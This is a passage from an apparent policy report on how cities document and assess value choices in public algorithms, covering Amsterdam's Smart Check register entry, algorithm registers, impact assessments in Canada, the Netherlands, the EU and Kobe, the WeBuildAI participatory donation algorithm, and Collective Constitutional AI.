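Many vendors also treated the form as advertising, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry where cities look for products. One small company wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another vendor answered the question about performance results by reporting that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. Some buyers encourage this. A city finance specialist told the researchers that they did not care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem.

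If vendors worry about competitors seeing their answers, a city could accept some of them in confidence where public records law allows. That would help city staff but leave residents uninformed. Vendors also have less reason to keep some defaults secret than others. Any customer can see that a repairs tool sorts by cost, whereas a chatbot's system prompt may contain methods that the vendor wants to protect.

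### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues still consider the FactSheet worthwhile because it gives cities and vendors something to discuss. A privacy specialist in a large city told them about a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap. The city and the vendor could then work on improving the system. Vague answers can also prompt better questions. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could then ask who reviews the output, how many cases they see and how often they change the result.

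On this view, a city should not rely on the form to judge a product's quality. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining it with independent audits, pilots and the city's own tests. They also advise the coalition against certifying products based on FactSheets alone.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews with people already involved in the coalition. The study did not compare what cities learned from vendors when they used the form and when they didn't. A conversation also helps only the people in it. A small town that later finds the same form in the registry will read the vague answer, not the explanation a larger city got by phone, unless the vendor updates the form.

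### Smart Check's register entry

Amsterdam described its welfare model, Smart Check, in the Dutch government's national Algorithm Register. The entry has these main fields.

| Field | What the city wrote |
|---|---|
| Goal and impact | To find applications worth investigating, spare other applicants an investigation, prevent debt and keep benefits affordable |
| Considerations | Three advantages: more equal treatment, better selection and fewer needless investigations |
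| Human intervention | Staff check each flagged application and make the decision, with training against trusting the model too much |
| Risk management | The names of several assessments, and a promise to monitor quality and fairness |
| Impact assessment | Three assessments, with a link to one |
| Data | Address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income |
| Technical design | The same three advantages, almost word for word |
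| Contact | A shared email address |
| Dates | An end date of September 2023 and no start date |

The city recorded the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the human checks, but not the threshold of 0.56. It mentioned analyzing the model for bias but did not name its fairness measure, the false positive share. Different measures gave conflicting results, so readers cannot tell what "more equal treatment" means without knowing which measure the city used.

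The city also left out the alternatives it rejected. It had considered the false discovery rate as a fairness measure and decided against it, and the Participation Council had called for the project to end. Both would have fit in the field for considerations, but the city listed only advantages there.

The entry is also out of date. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot, but it still describes the pilot as under way and the model as better than staff at choosing applications. It gives none of the pilot's results, so residents can see that Smart Check is no longer in use but not why the city stopped using it.

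### Which algorithms get into a register

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city AI registers in September 2020. *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, an editorial by Floridi from that year, reported five services in Helsinki's register, three in Amsterdam's, and a plan to list all of the cities' AI services eventually. Later registers differ in what they cover and whether anyone has to contribute.

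| Register | Coverage | Is entry compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (at launch) | Five services, mostly chatbots | No |
| Amsterdam (at launch) | Three services | No |
| Dutch national register | 1,421 descriptions by April 2026 | No, as of late 2025 |
| San José | Approved AI systems that affect the public | Yes, under the city's own procedures |
| San Francisco | AI systems, except those used only for internal administration or cybersecurity | Yes, under a city ordinance |

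The Dutch register is by far the largest of these, with 513 participating organizations in June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch transparency group, estimated that governments had published only 2 percent of their high-impact algorithms in two years. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that many entries are incomplete and that algorithms bought from vendors are a blind spot. This is a serious gap because most local governments buy their systems. Some may not even know which algorithms they have, and an earlier Gemeente.nu article reported that auditors had found Amsterdam without a good overview of its own.

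The Dutch parliament asked the government to examine whether entry in the register should be a legal duty (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital-rights group, wants the register to be compulsory and wants municipalities to publish their impact assessments.

San Francisco already has such a duty. Its ordinance requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about each system, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. But a legal duty does not guarantee a complete list. A state law required California's agencies to report automated systems that help make important decisions about people. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the state reported none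 in the first year. In the second, its technology department met with agencies and questioned them about their answers, and the total rose to six. One was COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, which the state's prison department had used for at least a decade. A city that makes registration compulsory therefore also needs someone to check the answers.

Even honest and complete reporting can miss value choices if it defines algorithms too narrowly. New York City's technology office, NYC OTI (2026), requires agencies to report a tool only if it uses machine learning, predictive analytics or similar methods. San José's handbook makes a full review optional for software that only follows fixed rules. A repairs tool that sorts requests from cheapest to most expensive follows a fixed rule, so both cities might leave it out even though it puts the boiler repair last. Bits of Freedom found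 that many municipal algorithms in the Netherlands are fairly simple sets of rules, mostly for detecting violations.

### The "Dutch Comfort" criticism

Floridi praised the first registers for treating AI as an ordinary public service that residents could monitor. He argued that officials would make better choices about AI if they knew someone might be looking. Cath and Jansen (2021) replied in *Dutch Comfort* that this was far too optimistic. Their title refers to the consolation that things could be worse.

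Cath and Jansen's first objection was about what the registers left out. The eight original entries covered mostly uncontroversial services and omitted welfare and policing, where algorithms had done the most harm. Cath and Jansen thought cities were unlikely to add them. Amsterdam also listed only its own systems, so its register included a camera project for monitoring crowds but not the facial recognition that the police were testing in the same places. The city later removed the camera project from the register's home page, and Cath and Jansen could not establish why.

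They also argued that a city registers a system after deciding to use it, so residents never get to discuss whether the city needs it. They warned of "ethics theater", in which a visible safeguard reassures people without protecting them. In their view, transparency leads to accountability only if someone acts on the information, and this work usually falls to a few underfunded experts, campaigners and journalists.

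Smart Check provides evidence for both sides. Amsterdam did register a welfare algorithm, which Cath and Jansen had considered unlikely. But the register entry dates from the 2023 pilot, more than a year after the Participation Council had objected to scoring applicants at all, and the city did not mention that objection. Residents could learn from the register that Smart Check existed and which office to contact, which is useful, but the entry gave them little help in challenging the city's choices.

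### What an adequate record would contain

To challenge a normative default, someone outside the department needs to know the setting, the alternatives, the reason for the choice, who is responsible for it and when the city will review it. The table applies this list to the invented repairs tool and to Smart Check's fairness measure.

| Part of the record | Repairs tool | Smart Check's fairness measure |
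|---|---|---|
| Setting | Cheapest repairs first | Equal false positive share for each group |
| Alternatives | Oldest request first, or most vulnerable tenant first | Equal false discovery rate |
| Reason | The council promised to halve the number of open requests | Each group should bear an equal part of the burden of needless investigations |
| Person responsible | Director of housing | Not in the register |
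| Date of review | March 1, or before any update to the tool | Not in the register |

Amsterdam had worked out the first three parts for its fairness measure, so publishing them would have taken only a few sentences.

The written record must give the exact setting. Residents learn much more from "the model flags applications that score above 0.56" than from "the model uses a threshold". The record should also list the likely effects of the alternatives, such as how many people a higher threshold would flag and how many errors it would miss. The reason for the choice should be specific enough to dispute. If the housing department cites the council's promise to reduce open requests, a tenant can answer that the housing code requires the city to restore heating within 24 hours. The person responsible should be an official with the power to change the setting, because a shared mailbox cannot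 be held accountable.

Both the vendor and the city have to contribute to this record, because the vendor knows which settings its product offers and only the city can explain why it chose a setting or accepted the default. The FactSheet already has a place to list the settings. If the vendor refuses to disclose one, the city should record the refusal, since a blank field could mean that no such setting exists.

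Officials may worry that publishing these details would help people cheat. Bits of Freedom is unconvinced by a similar argument against publishing impact assessments. Publishing a threshold carries little risk, because an applicant who knew that Smart Check's threshold was 0.56 would still need to know how much each fact added to the score. A city could publish the threshold and show the full calculation only to auditors.

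A city cannot write such a record for every setting, especially for a chatbot with dozens of instructions. It could start with the settings that affect who gets help or what people learn about their rights. An instruction not to give legal advice clearly qualifies. An instruction to keep answers short might also qualify, if it leads the chatbot to leave out an exception to the law.

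## How algorithmic impact assessments work

An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a structured review of a system's likely effects on people, which officials are meant to complete before they use the system. FactSheets and register entries, by contrast, mostly describe systems whose settings someone has already chosen. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) traces the idea of impact assessments to environmental impact statements for construction projects. Early proposals called for agencies, the public and outside experts to work on a system together over several rounds. In the assessments governments now use, officials carry out most of the review, often in the department that wants the system.

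### From screening to review

Assessments differ in length and detail, but most include roughly these steps.

| Step | What officials do | In the repairs tool |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Decide whether the system needs an assessment | It affects who waits for heat, so it does |
| Description | Record the purpose, data, settings and alternatives | Cheapest repairs first, instead of oldest or most vulnerable |
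| Affected groups | Identify whom the system could help or harm | All tenants, especially ill and elderly ones |
| Harms | Estimate how likely and how serious each harm is | A tenant with lung disease waits weeks for a boiler |
| Mitigation | Change the system or add safeguards | Change the ranking, or let staff move urgent jobs up |
| Sign-off | Approve the system, reject it or ask for changes | The director of housing decides |
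| Publication | Release the completed assessment | Tenants can read the reasons for the ranking |
| Review | Repeat the assessment on a schedule and after major changes | Staff reassess the tool before each vendor update |

Officials can most easily change a value choice at the description step, if the city has not yet bought a system. The housing department can then compare the three rankings and put its choice in the request for proposals. If it assesses a finished product, it may only be able to add a safeguard or refuse the product. After sign-off, the ranking stays until someone reopens the decision.

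Screening can end the process before anyone discusses values. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) report in *FRAIA in action* that some Dutch public bodies wanted to try an assessment but struggled to find a suitable case. They could not always tell whether a technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. The report recommends a short preliminary scan. The City of San José's *AI Policy Manual*, a GovAI Coalition template that other governments can adapt, suggests doing the full review whenever the risk level is unclear.

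### Canada's scoring tool

Canada's federal departments must complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a scored questionnaire, before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about a client. The rule does not bind Canadian cities, but the questionnaire is open-source software that any government may reuse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the May 2026 version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions produce a *raw impact score* of up to 169 points.

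| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, finances and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II up to 50 percent, Level III up to 75 percent and Level IV anything higher. Each level brings stricter duties than the one below it.

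The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80 percent of those points, the tool reduces the raw impact score by 15 percent. Below 80 percent, mitigation doesn't change the score.

For example, a department's planned system that scores 54 percent, or about 91 of 169 points, falls in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, just over 80 percent of the maximum, the score drops to 54 × 0.85 = 45.9 percent, which puts the system in Level II. With 61 points, it would stay in Level III.

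This drop from Level III to Level II removes important duties. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, a human must make the final decision at Level III, and the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, must approve the system. Level II requires neither, so the system may decide without direct human involvement. Staff must also complete training courses at Level III, while at Level II the department only has to document how the system works.

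The deduction can move any system with a raw score between 51 and about 59 percent from Level III to Level II, and any system between 76 and about 88 percent from Level IV to Level III. A system that drops to Level III is approved by the deputy head instead of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

The tool's point values are preset value judgments. Questions about data can add slightly more to the score than questions about effects on people and the environment. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none in any other area would score 31 percent, which is only Level II. Real systems would also earn points in other areas, but a city that copies the tool should decide whether it agrees with these weights.

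A city should also reconsider how the tool handles missing information. Under its instructions, officials who do not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a system look safer on the risk questions. For example, if a vendor refuses to describe its training data, the city may be unable to answer questions that would have added 8 points. A score that would have been 91 is then 83, or 49 percent, and the system moves from Level III to Level II. The city could instead give unknown answers the highest risk score, which would also give vendors a reason to disclose more.

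### Whether paperwork should lower the duties

The main argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for reducing risk. The mitigation questions cover measures such as checking data for bias, keeping audit trails and offering a way to appeal. These measures probably make a system safer, and a department may work harder on them if doing so lets it avoid some later duties. Experts and senior officials can then spend more time on systems with fewer safeguards.

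However, many of these questions ask whether a process exists, which does not establish that it works. A department might have an appeals process that few people know how to use. A final human decision is most valuable when other safeguards have failed, so the existence of those safeguards is a weak reason to drop it. The harm of a wrong decision also stays the same, so a completed privacy assessment does not help a family that wrongly loses a benefit.

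A department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could reach the required 62 with the other 67. This is an improvement on an earlier version, in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave consultation only 2 of 46 points.

A city adapting the tool could use the raw score to determine who must approve a system and whether a human makes the final decision, and use the mitigation score to help decide whether the system is ready to launch. Departments would still have a reason to add safeguards, but could not use them to avoid supervision.

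An accurate score can still leave out a value choice. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps organize work on claims, the department recorded that it had modified the process to prioritize active claims. That may be sensible, but it means other claims wait longer. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which required neither an expert review nor a notice to clients.

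*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. Officials had to answer subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, without room to explain. The questions about training data covered only its general type. The government has since expanded the questionnaire, but residents still cannot tell from the total score which values officials weighed or why.

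### Discussion instead of points

In 2021, Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, known by its Dutch abbreviation IAMA, for the Netherlands' Interior Ministry. The first version had 57 questions in four parts, covering why an organization wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, how staff will use the results and which fundamental rights it could affect.

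According to the summary in Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, officials ask which rights the algorithm could infringe, how likely an infringement is and how much it would affect a person. They then consider whether the effect is proportionate to the algorithm's purpose and whether they could explain their conclusion. The assessment does not produce a score. The second version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tool for discussion and decision-making among people with different expertise.

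For the repairs tool, officials would have to explain why closing more requests justifies leaving an ill tenant without heat. A tenant could challenge that explanation much more easily than a score of 54 percent, for example by pointing out that ranking by vulnerability would close only slightly fewer requests.

Scoring has the advantage that the same answers always lead to the same duties. Two Dutch teams could discuss identical systems and reach opposite conclusions, and a weak justification does not automatically mean that a senior official must approve the system. A city could combine the methods by using a score to decide who must review a system and a written justification to decide whether to use the system.

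The IAMA also covers the simple rule-based software that some registers leave out. It applies to any algorithm that may affect fundamental rights, according to ICTRecht's *AI in the public sector*, so even a repairs tool that only sorts by cost could be covered.

No general rule yet requires Dutch governments to complete the IAMA. The lower house of parliament asked the government in 2022 to require it before officials use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Van Marum, the state secretary for digital affairs, has promised to tell the Senate by the end of 2026 whether such assessments will become more binding.

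### The GovAI Coalition's form

The department that wants the system completes the GovAI Coalition's impact form, which also uses open questions instead of points. The questions in the City of San José's copy of the manual cover why the department chose automation, what other approaches it considered, and how residents could correct or appeal an error. They also cover who has the authority to stop the system and how the city would provide the service without it.

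These questions are useful, especially the one about stopping the system, because a city that cannot run a service without a tool has little power over the vendor. But the manual includes no question about which settings the department rejected, so officials could explain why they want software to rank repairs without explaining why it should put the cheapest ones first.

If a system poses a significant risk or is of particular public interest, the city then seeks residents' views in person. Its AI and cybersecurity officials approve or reject the proposal, and may need the council's approval for riskier systems. Residents have a chance to influence the decision because they comment before it is made, although the department has already written the proposal by then. After launch, the department submits a one- or two-page report each year on measures such as accuracy, effectiveness and cost.

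Some cities use much shorter forms. Before introducing an AI product, staff in Woodburn, Oregon, complete the city's *Checklist for AI Use*, which the department head signs. One yes-or-no question is whether anyone has tested the AI for fairness. A short form is realistic for a small city, and it may stop staff from adopting a tool without thinking. But a "yes" does not show which measure of fairness the tester used.

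### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that the duty covers bodies governed by public law, private operators that provide public services, and all users of certain kinds of systems. A company running a welfare office for a city could therefore have to assess its system too.

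Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) list six things the assessment must contain. The examples in the table are for an imaginary tool that selects welfare applications for investigation.

| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| The process in which the body will use the system | The first screening of applications |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every new application for two years |
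| The groups of people it is likely to affect | Welfare applicants, including parents and migrants |
| The specific risks of harm to those groups | Needless home visits and delayed payments |
| How humans will oversee the system | An employee checks every flagged application |
| What the body will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints | The director pauses the tool, and applicants can complain to a named office |

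A city could fill in all six without giving the tool's threshold, its measure of fairness or the alternatives the city considered. The city would have to describe the risk of needless home visits, but would not have to explain why it accepted 150 of them instead of 100. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organizations also record alternatives and ways to leave the contract, track errors and complaints during use, and update the assessment when the model or provider changes.

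The EU's AI Office is to produce a questionnaire for these assessments, possibly with an automated tool. The questionnaire would help small towns, but it could also encourage them to treat the assessment as a form to finish quickly. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) expects the assessments to be difficult in practice, because officials may have to consider every fundamental right a system could affect and how the effects differ between people.

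Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and the 2028 date to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 27 concerns the listed uses, so cities have until December 2027 to prepare.

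### Kobe's ordinance

Kobe, a Japanese city of about 1.5 million people, requires assessments under a local AI ordinance. The ordinance took full effect on September 27, 2024, according to Kobe City's *神戸市におけるＡＩの活用とルール整備* (2025). Article 6 of the bill that the mayor submitted, Kobe City's *神戸市におけるＡＩの活用等に関する条例* (2024), requires the city to estimate how likely an AI system is to affect residents' rights and interests, and how large the effect would be. The city must also look for ways to minimize harm while making its administration more efficient.

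The duty covers AI that helps the city make formal decisions, such as setting taxes or granting benefits. It also covers AI that helps prepare basic city plans or could seriously affect residents in other ways. The head of the section that wants the system completes a 48-item worksheet, and the office responsible for information security policy examines it. For other uses, the section head normally fills in a simpler checklist without that examination.

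Kobe City's *神戸市におけるＡＩの活用等に関する基本指針*, the guideline that accompanies the ordinance, also sets a review schedule. The section reports any changes since the first assessment after one year, and the security policy office examines every item again after five years. A major change to the system's functions, training data or users triggers an earlier examination of the items it affects. This schedule is clearer than a general promise of monitoring, but five years is a long time for a product that a vendor may update every month.

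The ordinance also requires contractors doing covered work for Kobe to get the city's consent before using machine learning, except to transcribe speech or read text from images. This applies to contracts signed from April 2025, and means the city can learn about AI that it did not buy itself.

However, neither the bill nor the guideline sets a level of risk at which the city must reject a system. The mayor can appoint outside advisers, but the city has to consult them only if it considers this necessary. In an emergency, the city can start using a system without assessing it first, but it must try to complete an assessment soon afterwards. When Kobe City asked for public comments on its draft, it received one, from a company that develops AI. The company had nothing to add about the risks and wanted the city to say more about the benefits.

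### Evidence on what assessments change

Two Dutch studies provide the best evidence on how officials use these assessments. Straatman, Muis and colleagues evaluated 15 pilots of the IAMA, held mainly in 2023. The organizers first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so they opened the pilots to other organizations. Municipalities ran eight of the 15. The pilots covered both systems already in use and systems that did not exist yet.

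Participants who had doubted the exercise's value were pleasantly surprised. They appreciated hearing from people with legal, ethical and technical expertise, and understood better why it was important to discuss fundamental rights. But they found the process slow at times and did not always know when an answer was good enough. Organizations also had difficulty getting everyone they needed to take part. Straatman and colleagues warn that officials could treat the assessment as a "checkbox" and write the desired answers without much thought.

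These positive reactions deserve some caution. The organizations volunteered, and Utrecht University helped run the pilots of a tool it had developed. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article about the same pilots, discloses that the Interior Ministry paid for them. Participants can also enjoy a discussion even if it has no effect on the system.

Blijden and colleagues instead examined ten completed assessments, supplied by five of the dozens of organizations the ministry had invited to submit them. They judged the answers to all 570 questions in the ten documents. In four assessments, officials had answered the great majority of questions fully and with reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

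Blijden and colleagues found that officials too often answered from their organization's point of view instead of that of the people an algorithm might affect. This is a serious weakness in a fundamental rights assessment. If nobody speaks for applicants, officials may describe a home visit as a routine check even though the applicant sees it as an intrusion.

Yet the interviews suggested that organizations that produced a poor document had sometimes still had a good discussion. All the organizations said the assessment had started a conversation about ethics, which many had rarely or never held before. Organizations with outside guides did not reliably give better answers, partly because the guides often concentrated on running the meetings. Even a well-written document may not prove much, because the researchers checked whether answers matched the questions and were consistent but could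 not check whether they were true.

Organizations also submitted six privacy assessments, and all were reasonable to excellent. European data protection law has required such assessments in certain cases for years, so officials may have had more practice and a stronger reason to complete them properly. If so, a legal duty could improve rights assessments too, but six assessments are too few to tell, and the five organizations that responded may have been unusually confident in their work.

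Neither study's summary reports how many systems officials changed or rejected because of an assessment, which is the most important gap in the evidence. A good discussion could have led a team to raise a threshold or abandon a project, but it could also have made officials more comfortable with their original plan. Amsterdam's Smart Check passed several reviews before its live pilot produced disappointing results. Cities could help fill this gap by recording a system's settings before and after each assessment and the reason for any change.

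### When the assessor wants the project to proceed

The department that completes an assessment usually wants to use the system. It may have promised savings, spent months on development or already chosen a vendor. Its staff know the service best, so excluding them would produce a worse assessment. But they also decide how serious a harm is, and in Canada their answers determine how closely anyone else examines the project. An official may be able to influence the result without lying, by choosing "moderate" instead of "serious" for a few uncertain harms.

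As one remedy, Straatman and colleagues recommend having a process supervisor with no stake in the content lead the discussion. They also recommend a shared pool of supervisors to help smaller governments. In an interview published as the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), one of the report's authors advises organizations not to give this role to their own project manager. An independent supervisor can make sure a skeptical lawyer or social worker gets to speak, but the department can still ignore what they say.

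Canada requires an outside expert review for systems at Level II and above. Under the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the department's answers and impact level. If there are discrepancies, the department should address them before the review continues. This check could catch a Level III system that was scored as Level II, but usually not one that officials wrongly placed in Level I, because Level I systems do not need a review.

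The reviewer then examines matters such as data quality, fairness and privacy. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. But the department also chooses the reviewer and may pay them. The guide recommends experts from outside the department, treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. A city could go further by letting its auditor or elected council choose the reviewer.

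Expert reviewers can find a wrong score or a faulty test more easily than they can settle a value choice, such as how many needless investigations are acceptable. Someone with political responsibility should make and sign that decision. But in Kobe, the office that examines the worksheet handles information security policy, and its expertise may not be the right kind for deciding who should get help first.

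Evidence from use can also correct an assessment that was too optimistic. In its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every case in which staff override the system, then use these records to fix problems. If repair staff moved urgent jobs up the list in 40% of cases, the city would have good reason to question the system's ranking, whatever the original assessment predicted. But a low override rate would not prove that the ranking was good, because busy staff may simply follow it.

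Small towns may not be able to afford independent reviews. Straatman and colleagues suggest that municipalities using the same algorithm coordinate their assessments. Twenty towns that buy the same welfare tool could share the cost of one thorough test of its accuracy and bias. Each town would still have to choose its own threshold, because a town with three investigators and a long waiting list may choose differently from one with ten investigators.

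## How residents' views are turned into settings

Before residents' opinions can change how an AI system behaves, people must recruit participants, write the question, combine the answers and turn the result into a number, a rule or an instruction. Ideally, someone also checks whether the finished system follows it. For example, tenants might tell the housing department that sick people should not wait for heat. Before the repairs tool can act on this, staff must decide which illnesses count and how far up the list to move a sick tenant's request. Tenants who agreed on the principle may disagree about both decisions.

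### A food charity's algorithm

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue has volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and caterers to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and a dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often picked whichever recipient was convenient, so 20 percent of the organizations got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted software that would recommend recipients, but it first had to decide how far a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need.

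In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people connected with the charity make this choice. The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one. The work took a year, and 15 participants completed every individual session.

The researchers chose eight factors that people had mentioned often in earlier interviews and that could be measured with reliable data. These were travel time, the recipient organization's number of clients, its clients' access to fresh food, their neighborhood's median income and poverty rate, the weeks since its last donation, its total donations in the past three months, and the type of food offered.

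Each participant then chose which recipient should get a donation in each of 40 to 50 random pairs. A program used these answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. The resulting personal model multiplies each factor by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a volunteer's model gives poverty a weight of 10 and travel time a weight of −4, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant shelter with a poverty score of 0.5 and a travel score of 0.8 gets 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 points. A nearby pantry with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 gets 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the shelter ranks higher. If the volunteer cared more about travel time and its weight were −6, the pantry would rank higher, by 1.4 to 0.2.

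Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen of them compared their rules with the model estimated from their choices, and ten preferred the estimated model. The two methods sometimes produced different values for the same person, so the priorities a city gets from residents will depend partly on how it asks. One employee's rules favored poor neighborhoods, but her choices between pairs put more weight on travel time because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the estimated model. A man from a recipient organization kept his rules, even though they predicted only 76 percent of his later choices and the estimated model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

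The people who ate the food did not take part, so staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, and that the clients knew little about the deliveries because recipient organizations generally don't tell them where food comes from. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree.

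### How the models vote

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points based on its place in a ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

Suppose five residents and four caseworkers have models that rank three families, A, B and C, for one housing voucher.

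| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five residents rank A, B, C | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 0 |
| Four caseworkers rank B, C, A | 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Total if residents count double | 20 | 18 | 4 |

Family B wins the Borda count by 13 points to 10 because it is nobody's last choice, although five of the nine voters put A first. If each resident's vote counts double, A wins by 20 to 18, and any resident weight above 1.6 is enough for A to win. The city could justify extra weight for residents because they live with the result, or extra weight for caseworkers because they know the families. The Borda count doesn't determine which reason is better, so whoever sets the weights makes a value choice.

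Whoever draws up the list of options can also change the result. If family C withdraws, each voter gives 1 point to whichever of the two remaining families they prefer, and A beats B by 5 to 4. The voucher goes to a different family, although no one has changed their mind about A or B.

In Pittsburgh, participants helped decide how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and *WeBuildAI* used the average of their suggestions. That gave employees 46 percent of the vote, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Participants favored employees because they thought employees knew the whole operation. Since only three employees took part, each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for each person from a recipient organization. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that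 the employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food, but she still considered the algorithm fair.

The system shows a dispatcher its top 12 recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher decides. The models were also useful for discussion. Employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs as much weight as the length of the drive.

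### Results on past donations

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organization gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
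| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organizations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' neighborhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without making the typical trip longer. Choosing recipients at random would have spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but without regard to need or distance.

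These results do not show that participation caused the improvement. Dispatchers worked from memory and tended to pick organizations they had used recently, so almost any program that tracked past donations might have spread the food better. A fairer test would have compared the collective algorithm with one the three employees designed alone. The simulation also applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face, such as opening hours and types of food.

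The researchers planned to put the system into use next, but *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of them, still illustrated the method with its performance on past donations. The evidence on how people felt about the process is stronger. All the participants told interviewers that being included made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer, though they were volunteers who already supported the charity.

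### A public constitution for a language model

People can set the weights themselves in a model with eight factors, but a language model has no such list of factors to weight. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried a different approach. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail.

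The method builds on Constitutional AI, a way of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two responses to a request, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the one picked. Anthropic's staff had put together the existing constitution, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced it with principles from the public.

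The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They screened out people who did not know what generative AI was, since an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

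The researchers then made several decisions that affected the result. They cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not fulfill, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Next, a program sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by how well both groups liked it:

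group-aware consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

This can produce a different result from counting votes. Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. If 98 percent of group 1 and 70 percent of group 2 agree with a statement, it has about 89 percent support overall and a score of 0.69. If 86 percent of each group agrees with a second statement, it has less overall support but a higher score, 0.74. The cutoff in the experiment was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

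The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They based this cutoff on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not on public opinion, because they wanted to be sure the training would work. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions.

### What changed in the model

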